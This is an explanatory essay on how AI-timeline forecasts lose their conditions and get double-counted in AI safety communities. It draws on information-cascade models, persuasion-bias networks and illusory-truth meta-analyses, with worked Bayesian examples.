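# Repetition, Illusory Truth and Information Cascades in AI Safety Communities

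## The suspected pattern and how it could be tested

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI will reach some named milestone, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher. People who work on the risks of advanced AI rely on timelines when they choose what to study and fund. Much of their writing about the future is conditional, describing what would follow if a milestone came early. Some of them suspect that as these claims circulate, people drop the conditions and repeat only the forecast, until a community believes its members independently reached a conclusion that most of them picked up from one another.

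In an invented example, a researcher writes on a forum: "If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers by the end of 2028, then protecting those systems from theft is the best thing to fund now." Further down, the researcher gives a 20% chance of that happening. A month later, somebody who liked the post says in a short talk: "With AI doing its own research by 2028, security is where the money should go." The speaker now treats the condition as given and leaves out the 20% estimate. An audience member then writes in a grant application: "Many in the field expect AI to take over AI research by 2028, so this project is urgent." Nobody has lied, but the "many" now include the researcher, who thinks automation by 2028 is unlikely. A grant-maker who has seen the post, the talk and the application may well count them as three separate opinions.

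The original post committed the researcher to very little. Suppose the researcher is 90% sure that security would be the best thing to fund if automation happens by 2028. With a 20% chance of automation by then, that contributes 18 percentage points (0.9 × 0.2) to the researcher's overall confidence that security is the best thing to fund. The post doesn't cover the other 80% of cases, so that overall confidence could be anything from 18% to 98%. The flattened claim might still be true, but the post gives no reason to believe it.

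### Five kinds of claim that lose their conditions

A qualifier is any wording that limits a claim, and an explicit "if" is the easiest kind to spot. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) bets that if transformative AI arrived within two years, it would be because a lab had recklessly set off a process of AI improving itself. Someone who repeated this without the "if" clause would be predicting imminent trouble, whereas Ord gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2038.

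Planning assumptions are harder to recognise, because the people who make them often leave out the "if" themselves. A commenter on Ord's essay argues that most people should focus on short timelines, while giving full automation of AI research only a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter thinks this focus has more leverage because few people are doing the work now, it is easier to aim at a world that resembles the present one, and the early scenarios are more dangerous. Someone who hears "we should focus on short timelines" can easily take it to mean "timelines are short".

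A scenario, by contrast, tells one story in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company whose systems go, during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at every task. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this one of many possible futures. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. Lifland accepted this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), because specific hypotheses help people think through how events might unfold. Ord complains that many media outlets still reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. Their reading was partly understandable, because Kokotajlo and colleagues also called the scenario their "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy.

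The year in the title also contributes to a subtler confusion between a timeline's mode (its single most likely year) and its median. The median is usually later, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but may arrive decades after the most likely year, which gives the distribution a long right-hand tail. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year in the forecast is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

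When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its writers' modal year, and their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had compared its old mode with a new median, which exaggerates any change in its views.

Caveats often appear apart from the number they qualify, so they are easy to omit when repeating it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, only much faster and more cheaply. For their headline chart, they assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his median was 2030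 after allowing for factors outside the models. The AI Futures Project later explained that part of the gap reflects doubts about the models themselves. Still, anyone who quotes 2027 as Lifland's forecast gives a date three years earlier than his adjusted median.

### Four links and what would test them

For the full suspected pattern to occur, people must drop the claim's qualifier, believe the claim more because they see it repeatedly, mistake copies of it for independent agreement, and then act or forecast based on that apparent agreement. Any of these steps can be absent while the others occur, so each needs its own evidence.

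The loss of qualifiers is the easiest part of the pattern to check. A researcher can compare each restatement of a claim with its source and count which conditions, probabilities and date ranges survive. Finding that people drop many more qualifiers than they add would support the suspicion. Finding that most qualifiers survive, or that readers of the shortened version can still supply the missing condition when asked, would weaken it. "Short timelines" may be harmless shorthand between two colleagues who both know the caveats, but it could mislead newspaper readers who don't.

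For the suspected pattern to hold, repetition must raise belief by itself. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has encountered it before. A common explanation is processing fluency, meaning that repetition makes a statement easier to take in and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. A fair test would show a forecast several times to some people and once to others, with no new reasons to believe it, and compare what they believe afterwards. Counting mentions on a forum would not test this, since people also repeat a claim more when the evidence for it is good. Even if repetition raises belief in trivia, it may not raise belief in contested forecasts among people who think about them for a living. If it did not, the suspected pattern would fail in the case that matters most.

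The grant-maker who counted three voices was double counting, which means treating reports that share a source as independent evidence. Agreement among such reports is a dependent consensus. Tracing a set of citations back to a single post does not prove that anyone was misled, because a careful reader may know they share a source and give them less weight. A better test would give one group several reports from a single source and another group the same number of independent reports. Equal confidence in the two groups would support the suspicion that people double count, while much lower confidence in the single-source group would count against it.

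How people respond to apparent agreement depends on how much they defer, which means moving their belief toward another person's because that person holds it. An independent impression is what somebody would believe from their own reading of the arguments, before deferring to anyone. Where forecasters publish both their independent impression and their forecast after deferring, the gap between the two measures deference directly. Otherwise, researchers have to check whether forecasts shift when other people's forecasts appear or when new results do.

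The AI Futures Project's history describes two changes in Lifland's forecasts, one that may reflect social influence and one that may reflect new evidence. In mid-2024, Lifland's median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the group equates with AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) fell from 2038 to 2035. Lifland attributed this at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. The cause is ambiguous, because those people also have arguments and Lifland admits to forgetting the exact reason. By December the median had fallen to 2032, after early output from a forecasting model and better scores than Lifland had expected on a test of AI research skill.

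Deference does not always lead people to earlier dates. Ord in effect recommends a good deal of deference, since he argues that because well-informed people disagree, one should give weight to all of their views and hold a broad distribution. The commenter on Ord's essay found that deferring made the distribution wider and the median later, though it also raised the probability of very short timelines.

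### Rival explanations for agreement

People may agree because they rely on the same evidence. Both of Lifland and Jurkovic's models rely heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. The forecasters still disagreed. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters they consulted gave 2033. Shared evidence is a good reason to agree, but forecasts based on it do not confirm one another. If METR's tasks are a poor guide, everyone who relied on them will be wrong together.

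Selection works earlier, by affecting who joins the field. Someone who expects advanced AI in a century has less reason to take up AI safety than someone who expects it in ten years, so AI safety researchers would lean toward short timelines even if they never spoke to each other. In 2021 Lifland, whose own median was then 2060, discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety for this reason.

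People have incentives to state some AI timelines rather than others, whatever the evidence. A founder can raise money more easily by predicting a near date, and an institute that advises on a danger is more in demand when the danger seems close. There are also incentives to give long timelines. AI researchers who remember how funding collapsed after earlier bouts of hype have reason to sound cautious, and for years a long timeline was the scientifically respectable view.

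These explanations predict different patterns. If people are responding to shared evidence, those who never read each other should change their views at about the same time, after the same result. If the cause is selection, newcomers should hold short timelines before they join and change little afterwards. If the cause is incentives, people should give funders a different date from the one they give their friends. If people are copying, they should change their views after they encounter others' conclusions, and they should repeat peculiarities of the original, such as an exact year or a mistake, which separate reasoning would rarely reproduce. All four explanations may hold in the same community.

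Somebody who treated the scenario's modal year as a firm forecast in 2025 reasoned badly, but the forecast may still turn out to be right. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035, but on 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### How the communities raised the worry themselves

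Members of these communities have voiced this suspicion themselves since March 2009, when Johnicholas (2009) posted *Information cascades* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. In an information cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information. The post worked through an example based on the forum's own voting.

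Suppose that 60% of posts are good, that each reader's private judgement is wrong 20% of the time, that readers can see earlier votes, and that they all try to vote correctly. The first reader starts from odds of 6:4 that a post is good. If the reader likes it, those odds are multiplied by 4:1, giving 6:1, and the reader votes up. If the second reader dislikes the post, the 1:4 from their own judgement cancels the 4:1 from the first vote. That leaves odds of 6:4, so the second reader votes up too. From then on, everyone votes up whatever they privately think. One in five bad posts will please its first reader and then get upvotes from everyone who follows.

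The example is unsettling because its readers reason perfectly. A commenter found an arithmetic error in Johnicholas's original post, which had to be rewritten. Johnicholas advised readers to vote their personal judgement and to "Broadcast novel evidence, not conclusions." Commenter Hal Finney compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because each reader does best to believe the consensus, but a consensus of people who vote that way means nothing. Another commenter proposed two separate votes, one cast before considering the consensus and one after.

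A third commenter, jimrandomh, doubted that votes have to cascade. Voters gain nothing by backing the winner, so they can report what they think, whereas people choosing between two restaurants want the better meal and have good reason to follow the crowd. Timelines seem more like the restaurant choice, because someone planning a career around a forecast wants the most accurate date available, whatever its source.

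LessWrong took up the subject again in 2019, when Ben Pace and a co-author posted a series of linked questions, listed on the forum's *Information Cascades* page. They asked how common cascades are in fields that seek intellectual progress, how much harm they do, how communities have responded, and how to model them when beliefs vary by degree. Their opening example was Greenberg's 2009 study of how citations built up a doubtful claim about β-amyloid and muscle disease. They offered up to $800 in prizes, half of it from the co-author through Metaculus AI, a new forecasting platform meant partly to help prevent such cascades in AI safety and policy.

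Some responses counted against the worry. One respondent pointed out that averaged forecasts in geopolitical tournaments had grown more accurate when analysts pushed them closer to 0% or 100%. That correction makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence, but much less sense when they have copied each other. Another user replied that newer data suggested the gain had been a fluke. The co-author saw a risk in the remedy because newcomers to a forecasting platform might give the crowd's current figure more weight than the evidence behind it deserved.

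Later proposals have focused on how people report their beliefs. A 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, offered example sentences for doing so. The commenter on Ord's essay usually states probabilities close to the view they would hold without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades", but concedes that after so many conversations this view is hard to separate from the one they hold when deferring.

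## Mathematical models: how copied beliefs outrun the evidence

The voting example that Johnicholas posted on LessWrong is a small case of a model that the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) had published seventeen years earlier in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They wanted to explain why people in one place so often behave alike, and why they sometimes all change at once. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model, also in 1992. Welch (2023) recalls in *IC*, a set of lecture slides, that neither side knew of the other's work.

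In the model, people decide one after another whether to do something, such as moving into a new line of research. At the outset, the move is equally likely to be good for everybody or bad for everybody. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability *p*, greater than one half. Each person also sees what everyone before them chose, but not their evidence. Everyone wants only to choose correctly and gains nothing by conforming. Anyone who finds the odds exactly even tosses a coin.

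### Ann, Bob, Carol and everyone after them

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. One multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If *p* is 0.7, favourable evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7:3 and unfavourable evidence has one of 3:7.

Ann chooses first. If her evidence is favourable, her odds go from 1:1 to 7:3, or 70%, and she makes the move. Bob can work out what Ann saw from her choice. If his own evidence is favourable too, his odds are 49:9, or 84%, and he follows her. If it is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin.

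Suppose Carol sees that Ann and Bob both moved. She knows what Ann saw, but Bob may have moved because of a coin toss. If the move is good, Bob had an 85% chance of following Ann (0.7 plus half of 0.3). If it is bad, he had a 65% chance (0.3 plus half of 0.7). His choice therefore shifts Carol's odds by only 85:65, compared with 7:3 for favourable evidence seen directly. Multiplying this by Ann's 7:3 gives Carol odds of about 3.05:1, or 75%, before she considers her own evidence. If that evidence is unfavourable, her odds drop to 1.31:1, or 57%, which still favours the move. She will therefore move whatever she has seen, which starts a cascade.

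Dan, who comes next, realises that Carol would have moved anyway, so he learns nothing from her choice. He starts from the same 3.05:1 odds and also moves, as does everyone after him. Once a thousand people have moved, a rational onlooker should still be only 75% sure that the move is a good one.

If Ann and Bob had chosen differently, Carol would have known that their evidence conflicted, and she would have been in Ann's position. Each new pair of people therefore either starts a cascade or wipes the slate clean. When the move is good, a pair starts a correct cascade with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2, because the first person needs favourable evidence and the second needs either favourable evidence or a lucky toss. The pair starts a wrong cascade with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. Pairs that cancel out only delay matters, so the chance that the queue eventually settles on the wrong choice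 is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

This gives 0.56/1.52, or 37%, for evidence that is right 60% of the time, and 0.39/1.58, or 25%, for evidence that is right 70% of the time. Cascades also start early. Even when private evidence is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about one in a thousand.

The exact figures depend on how people break ties. If Bob trusted his own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the chances of a wrong cascade would fall to 31% and 16%. When one option starts out as the favourite, as good posts did in Johnicholas's example, a single choice can be enough to start a cascade.

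Baltag, Christoff and colleagues (2013) proved in *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* that in some situations people cannot stop a cascade, however much they reason about one another's beliefs. Their proof uses a formal logic that tracks what each person believes about everyone else's beliefs. In such a situation, Carol may know she is in a cascade, but following is still her best bet. LessWrong's readers have had the concept since 2009, but on this result, knowing it is not enough to protect them. They would have to change what people can see of one another's evidence.

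### The evidence that nobody got to use

Bikhchandani and colleagues compared this queue with one in which people can see all the earlier evidence as well as the choices. In that second queue, evidence keeps accumulating, and a long enough run of contrary findings will reverse the group's choice. The table shows both queues, with only eleven people in the one where evidence is visible.

| Private evidence is right | One person alone is wrong | A long queue settles on the wrong choice | Eleven people who pool their evidence are wrong |
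|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% of the time | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 90% of the time | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

With 101 people and evidence that is right 60% of the time, open pooling gives the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. The queue is wrong 37% of the time, however long it grows, so watching everyone else's choices improves on one person's private guess by about three percentage points. The group has ample evidence, but nearly all of it stays private because the people who hold it have no reason to act on it.

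A respected first mover makes the group less accurate, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Suppose Ann goes first, and everybody knows that her evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob follows Ann even when his own evidence disagrees, and so does everybody after him. The whole queue therefore relies on Ann's evidence and is right 71% of the time. If Ann's evidence were also 70% accurate, the queue would be right 75% of the time. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem. The surveys of whom people in AI safety defer to address whether the field has leaders of this kind.

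The survey also covers the case where getting private evidence takes money or effort. Bob's evidence could at most balance Ann's, so it can never give him a strict reason to choose differently from her. He therefore won't spend even a little of either to get it, and neither will anyone after him. Forming one's own view of AI timelines takes a lot of time, so this version may be more realistic than the one in which evidence is free.

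### Why a weak report can turn a large crowd

The odds in Carol's cascade stay at 3.05:1 however many people join, so weak public evidence can end it. If somebody publishes a report against the move, and such reports are right only 60% of the time, the odds fall to about 2.03:1. The report is weaker than anybody's private evidence, but the next person with unfavourable private evidence now arrives at odds of 0.87:1 and declines. People's own evidence affects their choices again, which ends the cascade. In this example, any public report against the move that is right more than about 57% of the time would end the cascade, even after a million people had joined.

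Occasional public reports therefore make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public signal per thousand people raised this to 86%, and ten per thousand raised it to 98%. By contrast, when people conform because they fear punishment or enjoy fitting in, the conformity gets harder to break as more people join.

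One possible real case of a reversed cascade comes from a village in New Mexico. The share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The example is not very convincing, because by then the villagers had eaten the corn and could judge for themselves. AI timelines pose the same difficulty. If many people suddenly change their forecasts after one new result, the cause could be a cascade, or the result could be strong evidence in itself. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether people already had private doubts that they had seen no reason to act on.

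### Coarse choices and shared probabilities

The queue loses information because its members can only say yes or no. Carol makes the same choice at 57% as she would at 88%, so Dan can't tell how confident she is. If everyone instead announced an exact probability, and everyone else knew how they had reached it, Dan could work out Carol's evidence by comparing her figure with Bob's. Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out that a rational person then needs only the latest announcement, because it already reflects all the evidence so far. The group learns as well as if its members had shared all their evidence openly.

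People who report their beliefs honestly can still lose information if the scale they use is too coarse. In a calculation in their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues let people choose among evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 and penalised them by the square of their error. With evidence that is right 70% of the time and only three options (0, a half and 1), the first person picks a half whatever the evidence shows, because its expected penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.3 for the option the evidence favours. Later people learn nothing from that choice, so they make it too. Five options reduce the typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2, but with evidence that is right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three. A community that sorts its members into "short", "medium" and "long" timelines could lose a lot of weak evidence in this way.

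Many actions in AI safety are coarse. People take a job or turn it down, fund an application or reject it, sign an open letter or don't, and vote a post up or down. The distributions that Kokotajlo and Lifland publish are at the other extreme. Most conversation falls in between, with remarks such as "my timelines are short" or "I'd say 2030".

Even a precise number is of limited use to a reader who doesn't know where it came from. For example, anyone who saw only Lifland's mid-2024 median of 2035 couldn't separate any new evidence behind it from opinion borrowed from others.

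The cascade model also fits jobs and grants imperfectly. In the model, the move is equally valuable however many people have made it. The commenter on Ord's essay, however, favoured work on short timelines partly because few people were doing it. That reason weakens as more people join, which works against a cascade. People in AI safety also often explain their decisions at length, whereas Ann and Bob say nothing. This is a weaker reason to doubt the model, because the 2021 survey describes a version in which each person sees the previous person's private evidence, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever.

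The same commenter's case shows that onlookers can misread a choice even before a cascade starts. Carol can learn from Ann's choice because they want the same thing and would act at the same level of confidence. But the commenter planned around early automation without thinking it likely, so an onlooker can't infer a forecast from that choice. Strict cascades therefore plausibly explain how people in AI safety crowd into the same projects, but they don't explain well how a particular date spreads among people who state probabilities.

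### Counting one source many times

Double counting can happen even when people share the evidence itself and not just a coarse choice based on it. Suppose a source offers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 for some claim. Someone who starts at even odds and hears it once should move to 3:1, or 75%. Even if five people pass on that same evidence accurately, a listener who treats their reports as independent will multiply by 3 five times and reach 243:1, or 99.6%.

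The error grows faster when the people in between also listen to one another. Eyster and Rabin modelled people who take each earlier person's stated belief as that person's private evidence, forgetting that earlier people had listened too. Suppose only the first person has any evidence, with the same likelihood ratio of 3. The first two people both end at 3:1. The third hears both and multiplies their odds to get 9:1. The fourth multiplies 3, 3 and 9 to get 81:1, and the fifth reaches 6,561:1, or 99.98%. From the third person on, each counts the original evidence twice as many times as the person before, so the tenth counts it 256 times.

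In a richer simulation by Eyster and Rabin, everyone received fresh private evidence, some of it very strong, and announced an exact belief. Fully rational people always learn the truth in the long run under these conditions, but the naive ones became certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. They had counted misleading early evidence so heavily that no amount of later evidence could make up for it. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, found a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always run to one extreme or the other, and repaired it, so the conclusion still holds.

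Cascades and double counting affect confidence differently. Rational people can't often be both very confident and wrong. If a claim starts at even odds and is false, the chance that a rational person becomes 99% sure of it is at most 1 in 99. People in a rational cascade stay only moderately confident, like Dan at 75%, and a weak report can change their minds. Double counters grow more certain with every repetition. Contrary evidence as strong as the original would lower the odds held by the fifth person in the chain only from 6,561:1 to 2,187:1. Confidence that rises without new evidence and barely responds to contrary evidence would therefore suggest double counting.

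The remedy is to discount agreement by the amount of copying behind it, but people can discount too much. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by the economist Aislinn Bohren in which some people see what others chose and some don't, and nobody knows who is which. People learn the truth if their estimate of how much copying goes on is roughly right. If they greatly underestimate it, they can become sure of a falsehood. If they greatly overestimate it, they dismiss long runs of agreement as imitation, and their beliefs swing back and forth forever. A reader who dismisses every short AI timeline as copied is also making an error.

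### How position in a network decides whose view wins

People in a community talk to one another repeatedly, and what someone said last month comes back to them through friends. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modelled people who fail to allow for this repetition, a failure they called persuasion bias. In the simplest version, everyone starts with an estimate of some number. In each round, they replace it with the average of their own estimate and those of the people they listen to, treating everything they hear as new. Over time the group converges on a weighted average of the starting estimates, with weights that depend on who listens to whom.

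*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) studies a network of four people. The names and AGI dates used here are invented. Erin expects AGI in 2029 and listens only to Frank. Frank expects it in 2031 and listens to Erin and Grace. Grace expects it in 2037 and listens to everyone. Hugo expects it in 2043 and listens to Erin and Grace. If all four are equally well informed, the best group estimate is the average of their dates, 2035.

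After one round of averaging, Erin says 2030, Frank a little over 2032, Grace 2035 and Hugo a little over 2036. In the next round, Hugo hears Erin's 2030 and treats it as new information, although half of it comes from the 2029 estimate Hugo has already heard. Erin's starting estimate eventually gets 38% of the weight, Frank's 36%, Grace's 19% and Hugo's 7%. Without learning anything about AI, the group settles on 2032, which is three years too early.

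Erin has the most influence because all three of the others listen to her. Frank and Grace each have two listeners, but one of Frank's is Erin, who passes his view on to everyone, so he has nearly twice Grace's influence. Grace is the only one who hears all four starting estimates, but this gives her no extra influence. If the others had understood the network, they could have used her estimate, which is the correct average after one round. Frank and Hugo could have adopted it in the second round, and Erin could have got it from Frank in the third.

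This mechanism can also push estimates later. If Erin started at 2043, Frank at 2037, Grace at 2031 and Hugo at 2029, the average would still be 2035, but the group would settle between 2037 and 2038. Repetition doesn't always distort the result, though. If the four sit in a circle and each exchanges views with both neighbours, the group still double-counts estimates, but it does so evenly, so each starting estimate gets a quarter of the weight and the group arrives at 2035.

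The experiment by Brandts and colleagues supported these predictions. In the lopsided network, the four positions had estimated weights of 36%, 34%, 22% and 7%. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) had found in a different network that people also gain influence by listening to many others, which would help Grace. Counting the people who say "2032" is a poor way to judge how much evidence supports the date, because one would also need to know who had been listening to Erin.

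### When the condition is lost as well

In all these models people pass on the claim itself correctly. The suspicion about AI timelines adds that they also drop its conditions, and the cost of that is simple to work out. Let X be "AI systems automate AI research by the end of 2028" and Y be "AGI arrives by the end of 2030". Suppose a researcher gives X a 30% chance, Y an 80% chance if X happens, and Y a 10% chance if it doesn't. The researcher's overall probability for Y is

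P(Y) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

Suppose a researcher thinks there's a 30% chance that research is automated by 2028, an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The researcher's overall probability of AGI by 2030 is then 31%, so someone who drops the condition and repeats "there's an 80% chance of AGI by 2030" overstates it by 49 percentage points. In general, the overstatement equals the probability that the condition fails (here 0.7) times the difference the condition makes to the probability of the outcome (here 0.8 − 0.1, also 0.7). Dropping the condition is harmless when it is nearly certain or hardly changes that probability. The overstatement is largest when the condition is unlikely but makes a large difference, as in many claims about AI risk.

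Now suppose five people repeat the shortened claim to a grant-maker who starts at even odds. The grant-maker treats them as independent forecasters who also started at even odds. Each forecast of 80% then counts as a likelihood ratio of 4, and the five ratios multiply to give odds of 1,024:1. The grant-maker ends up 99.9% sure of something that the only person who studied the question considers unlikely. The table shows the two errors separately.

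| | Grant-maker counts one report | Grant-maker counts five |
|---|---|---|
| Reports keep the condition and give 31% overall | 31% | 2% |
| Reports drop the condition and give 80% | 80% | 99.9% |

If the condition had been kept, double counting would have made the grant-maker far too doubtful about AGI by 2030, because repetition exaggerates whatever people repeat. In this example, losing the "if" turns a reason for doubt into a reason for belief, and double counting then makes the belief extreme.

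The 99.9% also depends on the grant-maker multiplying the reports together. If the grant-maker averaged them with the starting belief instead, as people do in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, five reports of 80% and a starting belief of 50% would give 75%, and no number of repetitions could push the result above 80%. Five reports of 31% would give 34%, close to the correct figure. So when people average, nearly all the error comes from the lost condition.

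## Experiments on repetition and belief

The illusory truth effect can make a statement seem truer after a single earlier reading. Unlike double counting, it does not require listeners to make a mistake about sources. It is therefore the obvious candidate for the second link in the suspected pattern, where repetition by itself raises belief.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. Their participants judged the truth of plausible statements that few people could be sure about, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" (true) and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (false, since it is a rodent). Two and four weeks later they judged new lists that repeated some of the earlier statements. Hassan and Barber (2021) recount in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that the repeated statements got higher ratings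 at each session, and that the false ones gained as much as the true ones.

Later researchers simplified this into a two-phase experiment. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements and do a small task with them, often rating how interesting each one is. After a break of a few minutes to several weeks, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes the old statements with new ones. In a well-designed version, the experimenter swaps the lists between participants, so each statement is old for some people and new for others. If old statements still get higher truth ratings on average, the earlier reading must be the cause.

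### Why a familiar statement seems truer

Most psychologists attribute the effect to processing fluency, or how easily people take in a statement. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people also gave higher truth ratings to statements in a legible font or in easily understood speech. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which participants who had learned to associate ease with falsehood rated repeated statements as less true.

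The referential account offers a possible explanation of why repeated statements are easier to process. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, illustrate it with the statement that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most readers already connect the highway with roads, but not with "longest". On this account, reading the statement links these ideas in memory, so they fit together better the next time. Repetition should therefore help only if it keeps the original meaning, and a second statement that uses the same words to say something inconsistent with the first should gain nothing.

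Trusting a familiar statement can be reasonable. Any fact has one true version and many false ones, so people probably repeat the true version more often than any single false one. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, add that if something sounds familiar, somebody has probably asserted it, and people mostly try to say true things. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of having heard a given true statement before and a 20% chance of having heard a given false one. Familiarity then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should raise the person's confidence from 50% to 60%. The experiments mislead people by making statements familiar in a setting where familiarity is not evidence of truth.

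This defence is weaker for AI timelines than for trivia. People can look up which metal is lightest, and each correction helps the true answer spread. The right date for AGI's arrival has no such advantage yet, because nobody can look it up. People may still repeat one date more than others because the arguments for it are better, but also because it is alarming or easy to remember.

### How large the effect is

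Ye and colleagues combined 366 measured effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated an average effect of *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. The measure *g* is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread. This lets researchers compare studies that used different rating scales.

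In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants rated truthfulness from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful), and the standard deviation was about 0.7 points. An effect of 0.37 standard deviations is therefore about a quarter of a point. Truth ratings aren't probabilities, but on a scale stretched to run from 0 to 100%, that would be about five percentage points. By comparison, dropping the "if" in the worked example of a lost condition overstated the probability of AGI by 2030 by 49 percentage points.

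Publication bias arises when striking results are more likely to be published than disappointing ones. Ye and colleagues found that small studies reported larger effects than large ones, and that fewer small studies than expected had weak or negative results. To correct for this, they worked out how reported effects grow as studies become less precise, then estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. They warn that the method is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

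The underlying effect varies widely between experimental set-ups. Its standard deviation, calculated from the variances that Ye and colleagues report, is about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one set-up in five would show no gain from repetition, or a loss. Some of these would be experiments in which researchers told participants that a statement was false. Together, the experimental features that Ye and colleagues coded account for only about 37% of the variation between studies.

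Some researchers doubt that anyone can calculate a sound average. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it after a trial run because too many papers left out the figures they needed. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* catalogues 181 studies instead. Ye and colleagues faced the same gaps and had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effects, and the correlation between ratings of repeated and new statements for 282. When they tried the lowest and highest values found in other studies, the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. The missing figures are therefore unlikely to have created the effect, although the average is not reliable to two decimal places.

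### What each further repetition adds

Most experiments repeat a statement only once, but someone who follows AI safety may see the same forecast dozens of times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements, such as one about the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times in a single session and asked them a week later to rate how true the statements were.

| Times shown a week earlier | Average rating, first experiment (51 people) | Average rating, second experiment (57 people) |
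|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

One showing before the rating session raised ratings by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. Eight more showings together added less than that, and the last 18 added only 0.09 points. A logarithmic curve, on which each extra showing adds less than the one before, fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

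This is very different from the double counting in the models, where a listener who multiplies the odds by 3 at every repetition is practically certain after five. Even after seeing a statement 27 times, Hassan and Barber's participants rated it, on average, more than a point below the top of the scale. But they had no reason to think that 27 people had vouched for it, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when a claim seems to come from many people.

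Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier experiment in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared between one and seven times in the interview. Repetition made the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their ratings. People may be similarly suspicious of an organisation that campaigns on short AI timelines, but probably not of a date that colleagues mention in passing.

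### Rewording, headlines and careful first readings

Ye and colleagues also compared averages for different kinds of experiment, and several of the comparisons are relevant to how people discuss AI. The averages in the table aren't adjusted for other differences between the studies.

| Kind of experiment | Average effect (*g*) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Statement repeated word for word | 0.36 | 350 |
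| Statement reworded with the same meaning | 0.63 | 16 |
| Plain statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Participants only read or heard the statement at first | 0.47 | 73 |
| Participants did an unrelated task with it at first | 0.42 | 213 |
| Participants judged its truth at first | 0.10 | 78 |

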